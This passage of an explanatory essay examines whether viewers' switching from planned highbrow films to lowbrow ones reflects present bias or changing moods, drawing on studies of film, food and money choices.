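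Streaming services could provide better evidence than DVD rental, because they can record when a viewer saves a film to a watchlist and when she plays it. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have used such records to compare highbrow and lowbrow films. The closest recent work concerns how much people watch. Marginal Revolution's *Short Videos, Big Self-Control Problems* (2026) reproduces the abstract of a study by Renjie Bao of Princeton, who used data from an American platform for dramas split into one-minute episodes. Bao inferred viewers' plans from how much credit they bought, and estimates that paying users watched 82.1% more than they intended. In Bao's model, a temptation lasts 11.2 minutes on average, long enough for a viewer to watch several episodes. In Bao's simulations, longer units and breaks reduce the overconsumption.

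## Whether choosing differently for later shows present bias

A person can pick a comedy for tonight and a documentary for next week without contradicting herself, because the choices are for different evenings. She contradicts herself only if she would drop the documentary when next week comes. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, separated three properties that are easy to confuse here. He defined them for sums of money on different dates, but each can be restated as a question about films.

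- *Stationarity*: choosing today, does she pick the same kind of film for tonight as for an evening next week?
- *Time consistency*: does she pick the same kind of film for that evening next week whether she chooses today or on the evening itself?
- *Time invariance*: when she chooses for the same evening, does she pick the same kind of film today as she does a week from now?

Halevy proved that any two of stationarity, time consistency and time invariance imply the third. A viewer can choose a kind of film today for tonight (A), today for an evening next week (B), and next week for that same evening (C). Stationarity means A = B, time consistency means B = C, and time invariance means A = C, so any two of these equations give the third. With only two kinds of film, at least two of the three choices must match, so either all three properties hold or exactly one does.

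| A: tonight, chosen today | B: next week, chosen today | C: next week, chosen then | What holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| lowbrow | lowbrow | lowbrow | all three |
| lowbrow | highbrow | lowbrow | time invariance only |
| lowbrow | highbrow | highbrow | time consistency only |
| highbrow | highbrow | lowbrow | stationarity only |

Present bias leads someone to choose a lowbrow film for tonight and a highbrow film for later, then switch to lowbrow when the later date arrives. Someone who sticks with the highbrow film may simply have wanted something light the first night. Read, Frederick and Airoldi (2012), in *Four days later in Cincinnati*, give a similar example with money, in which a boy violates stationarity without changing his mind. His girlfriend has a birthday in three weeks and he needs to buy a present, so he might prefer $100 now to $110 in four weeks, yet prefer $110 in 30 weeks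 to $100 in 26.

Halevy measured all three properties in 117 economics students in Vancouver. They chose between $100 on one date and amounts from $99 to $110 a week later, with the $100 due either immediately or in four weeks. Four weeks later, they chose again between $100 immediately and the same amounts a week later. In this second session, 56 students kept their earlier answer for those dates, although 15 of them had answered differently for now and for later in the first session. The other 61 changed their answer, although 25 of them had answered the same for now and for later. A researcher relying on the first session alone would have wrongly expected the 15 to change their answers and the 25 to keep theirs.

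The 1999 film experiment provides some evidence on all three properties. Simultaneous choosers made choices A and B, so the difference between their films for tonight and for next week relates to stationarity. Sequential choosers made choices A and C, which relate to time invariance, although they had already watched other films by the time they made choice C. To test time consistency, Read, Loewenstein and Kalyanaraman had to compare choice B in one group with choice C in the other.

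A comparison between groups shows only the net change. Suppose that 37% of simultaneous choosers picked a lowbrow film for next week and 66% of sequential choosers picked one when the day came. The 29-point difference would arise if 29% of people would abandon a highbrow plan and nobody would abandon a lowbrow one. It would also arise if 63% would abandon a highbrow plan and 34% a lowbrow one, which would look more like fickle taste than present bias. Simultaneous choosers also picked several films together, so diversification could explain part of the gap.

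### Uncertainty about one's future mood

A person who plans to watch a highbrow film and then watches a lowbrow one may still be consistent if she has learned in the meantime what mood she is in. Strack and Taubinsky (2021) make this objection in *Dynamic Preference “Reversals” and Time Inconsistency* to a group of studies in which they include the 1999 film experiment and the later study of Quickflix rentals.

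Suppose that on two evenings in three a viewer would get 1 unit more from the lowbrow film. On the third evening she feels alert and serious, and would get 6 units more from the highbrow film. A week ahead she doesn't know which kind of evening it will be. The expected advantage of the highbrow film is

(1/3 × 6) − (2/3 × 1) = 1.33,

so she chooses it in advance. On the evening itself she knows her mood, and she takes the lowbrow film 67% of the time. She has no present bias and would make the same plan again. All her changes go from highbrow to lowbrow, because someone who has planned a highbrow film can change in only one direction.

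The example works because the highbrow film is rarely the better choice, but is much better when it is. If the lowbrow film is better by g with probability q, and the highbrow film is better by h the rest of the time, she plans the highbrow film whenever h/g is greater than q/(1 − q). If q is two-thirds, h must be more than twice g. That doesn't seem far-fetched for films. Nearly a third of the Quickflix customers who explained why they had returned films out of order said they had been saving the highbrow one for the right mood.

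Uncertainty about future moods can produce the lowbrow shares of 66%, 37% and 29% that Bushong reports for tonight, day 7 and day 14. Suppose that everyone is in the mood for a lowbrow film 66% of the time, and that people who can't foresee their mood choose a highbrow film. If 56% of people can foresee their mood a week ahead, the lowbrow share for day 7 is 0.56 × 66% = 37%. If 44% can foresee it two weeks ahead, the share for day 14 is 0.44 × 66% = 29%. Nobody has measured how many people can foresee their moods, but it is reasonable to assume that fewer can do so two weeks ahead than one.

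Strack and Taubinsky prove that a record of changed choices can rarely distinguish present bias from changing moods. When there are two options, the record rules out a consistent person whose moods vary only if she reverses her plan every time. Someone who planned a highbrow film for 50 Fridays and watched a lowbrow one on all 50 would be hard to call consistent. If she kept to the plan on one Friday, changing moods could again explain her choices, though the highbrow film would have to be more than 49 times as important to her on that Friday as the lowbrow film was on the others. They know of no study that found a complete reversal.

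Prices would be more informative than choices. Strack and Taubinsky (2026), in the published version of the paper, conclude that researchers can identify inconsistency where people can put a price on their preferences. Suppose viewers state how much of the money due to them much later they would give up for the film they prefer. Asked in advance, the viewer with changing moods would give up 1.33 units for the highbrow film. Asked on the evenings themselves, she would give up 6 units for the highbrow film a third of the time and 1 unit for the lowbrow film the rest of the time, which also averages 1.33 in favour of the highbrow film.

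The person with β = 0.5 from the earlier example would give up 2 units of later money for the highbrow film in advance, but 2 units for the lowbrow film on the night. The lowbrow film is better by only 1 unit on the night, but β also halves the value of the later money. Unlike a consistent person's average, hers changes with the date of the choice. The test assumes that later money is worth the same to her in every mood.

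Prices would still not show why a film's value changed. Read and colleagues describe an experiment by Trope and Liberman (2000) in which people chose between a dry, informative film and a funny, uninformative one. People prompted to think about learning chose the informative film for the distant future and the funny one for right away, much as in the 1999 experiment. But those prompted to think about getting into a good mood were more likely to choose the funny film for the future than for the present, which present bias can't explain. Trope and Liberman's explanation is that people judge distant events by their main goal and near ones by their details, so a delay favours whichever film serves the goal they have in mind.

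### Studies that asked the same people twice

Asking the same people twice at least shows how many change their minds and in which direction. Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, offered 200 people a choice between fruit and junk food, such as an apple or a chocolate bar, to eat a week later. When the week was over, everyone was unexpectedly allowed to choose again. Read and colleagues report that 99 people chose fruit in advance and only 34 on the day. Seventy switched from fruit to junk food and 5 switched the other way.

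Read and van Leeuwen also varied how hungry people were. Among the 50 who were hungry on both occasions, 11 chose fruit in advance and 4 chose it on the day. Among the 50 who were full on both occasions, 37 chose fruit in advance and 15 chose it on the day. Hunger affects what people want, but a change in hunger can't explain why fewer people in these two groups chose fruit on the day.

Strack and Taubinsky nevertheless reproduce the overall result with consistent people. In their example, one person in five turns out to feel gorged on the day and strongly prefers something healthy, while everyone else slightly prefers junk food. If 38% can't foresee how they will feel, about half choose fruit in advance and a fifth choose it on the day. This explanation fits rather poorly with the people who were hungry both times. Nine of them switched to junk food and two to fruit, though 11 switches are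 too few to settle this.

Sadoff, Samek and Sprenger (2020), in *Dynamic Inconsistency in Food Choice*, ran the test in people's homes. They enrolled 389 shoppers from low-income neighbourhoods of Chicago and Los Angeles in a free grocery delivery service, without telling them it was an experiment. Each shopper filled a $10 basket from a list of 20 foods, half of them fruit and vegetables, the other half sweets and salty snacks. A week later the delivery person brought the basket and unexpectedly offered up to four exchanges.

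Forty-six percent of the shoppers made at least one exchange on a delivery where they had not been able to rule out changes in advance. They changed 203 baskets. The balance between produce and snacks shifted in 112 of these, and 96 of those shifts were away from produce. The direction is as clear as in the snack study, but the average effect is small. Across all baskets, including unchanged ones, shoppers gave up about one item of produce for every five baskets. Only the produce was perishable in Chicago, so some shoppers might have swapped fruit because it was bruised. But Sadoff and colleagues found a similar shift in Los Angeles, where they used mostly perishable foods of both kinds.

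They also argued that random shocks should not push exchanges in any particular direction. The viewer with changing moods is a counterexample, since she only ever switches to lowbrow films. Strack and Taubinsky add that shoppers' tendency to switch to less healthy food was only weakly correlated from one delivery to another, with correlations between 0.2 and 0.33. Stable differences between people therefore explain about 4% to 11% of the variation, and moods and new information could explain much of the rest.

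Before a later delivery, Sadoff and colleagues let shoppers give up the chance to make exchanges. Of the shoppers who had made no exchanges before, 60% gave up the chance, compared with 44% of those who had. Sadoff and colleagues infer that people with the largest self-control problems may be the least aware of them. But shoppers whose tastes vary from week to week would also have good reason to keep the chance to make exchanges.

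Results for money look different. Read and colleagues had 128 people choose on four consecutive Tuesdays between sums paid a week apart, such as £20 now or £21 next week. Between their first choices and those they made when the smaller sum was available immediately, people switched 86 times, 44 times to the smaller, sooner sum and 42 times to the larger, later one.

In a second experiment, 201 Americans chose between a $20 Amazon gift certificate in three weeks and a $21 one in five weeks. Three weeks later they were unexpectedly asked to choose again, when the $20 certificate would arrive within an hour. Nineteen switched to the sooner certificate and 20 to the later one. Read and colleagues estimate that between 43% and 58% of changes with money go in the impatient direction, compared with 88% to 99% in the snack study. Of Halevy's students, 61 changed their choice and 37 of those became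 more impatient, which he could not distinguish from an even split.

Food choices don't always become less healthy on the day either. Danzer and Zeidler (2024), in *Present Bias in Choices over Food and Money*, followed 73 students at a college canteen in Bavaria who ordered lunch from the full menu both a week ahead and on the day. The students knew they would choose twice, and they ate the meal straight after the session. On the day they moved towards less healthy main dishes but healthier desserts, so whole meals were about as healthy as those ordered in advance. The main dishes alone would have looked like evidence of present bias.

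### Why money and goods give different results

People can spend money later than they receive it, but Read and colleagues put more emphasis on craving, which chocolate on a table arouses and a gift certificate usually doesn't. They take this from Loewenstein's work on how hunger and similar states affect choice. Someone in a room with no smell of food might choose fruit over bacon, even if she could have either at once, and then change her mind when she smells bacon frying. Food that people can smell is usually food they can eat soon, so it is easy to mistake an effect of the smell for an effect of time.

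Money may work more like food for people who are short of it. In Halevy's experiment, 25 students took the immediate $100 over every later amount in at least one session. These 25 included 18 of the 37 students who became more impatient. Cheung, Tymula and Wang (2022), in *Present bias for monetary and dietary rewards*, found strong present bias for both money and food among 697 low-income Chinese high school students. Perhaps these students would have spent the money quickly. Those who were more present-biased about money also tended to be more present-biased about food, whereas Danzer and Zeidler found no such relation in Bavaria.

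Like food, a film gives much of its pleasure at once, but a title on a list is less likely than a chocolate bar to arouse a craving. Tiredness after work might have an effect similar to that of a craving. If so, a viewer's choice would depend on how tired she is when she chooses, and she might choose lowbrow films for next week too if she planned them late on a tiring day.

### What people really want

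Read, Loewenstein and Kalyanaraman closed their paper by asking whether simultaneous or sequential choice comes closer to what people really want. The argument for trusting choices made in advance is that immediate pleasure doesn't distort them. When the person with β = 0.5 chooses in advance, she compares the films' full values and picks the highbrow film, which gives her 12 units in all. If she chooses on the night, she picks the lowbrow film and gets 10. Sadoff and colleagues report that economists usually favor the advance choice, but regard this as only a tradition.

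The viewer with changing moods does better by deciding each evening. If she commits herself to the highbrow film, she gains an average of 1.33 units per evening compared with always watching the lowbrow one. If she decides on the night, she gains 6 units every third evening and loses nothing on the others, an average of 2. Whether choosing in advance is better therefore depends on why people switch. People who choose in advance also err by expecting to tire of their favourites sooner than they do.

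Sadoff and colleagues tried to judge whether shoppers' advance orders or their choices at the door served them better. They estimated how much shoppers valued different kinds of food, first from the advance orders, then from the choices at the door, and finally from only the foods that a shopper had treated the same way both times. Exchanges lowered the value of the typical inconsistent shopper's basket by about 5% under the first set of values and raised it by about as much under the second. Under the third, exchanges left half of the inconsistent shoppers worse off. Forcing everyone to keep the advance order would have harmed about 15% of shoppers according to the advance values and about 30% according to the values at the door.

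Vosgerau, Scopelliti and Huh (2020), in *Exerting Self-Control ≠ Sacrificing Pleasure*, argue that choosing pleasure is a failure of self-control only if it goes against one of the person's long-term goals and she expects to regret it. By this definition, a viewer who has resolved to get to know the classics but puts on another comedy, knowing she will be sorry, has failed at self-control, while a viewer who enjoys both kinds of film and is tired on Tuesday has not. A record of their choices could look exactly the same. A highbrow film planned for next week might reflect a long-term goal, but it might equally reflect a guess about next week's mood.

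People don't always wish later that they had kept to their plans, either. Read and colleagues cite several studies in which people looking back on their lives mostly regretted the times they hadn't indulged themselves. To find out whether the same is true of films, researchers would have to ask viewers some weeks later which choices they were glad they had made.
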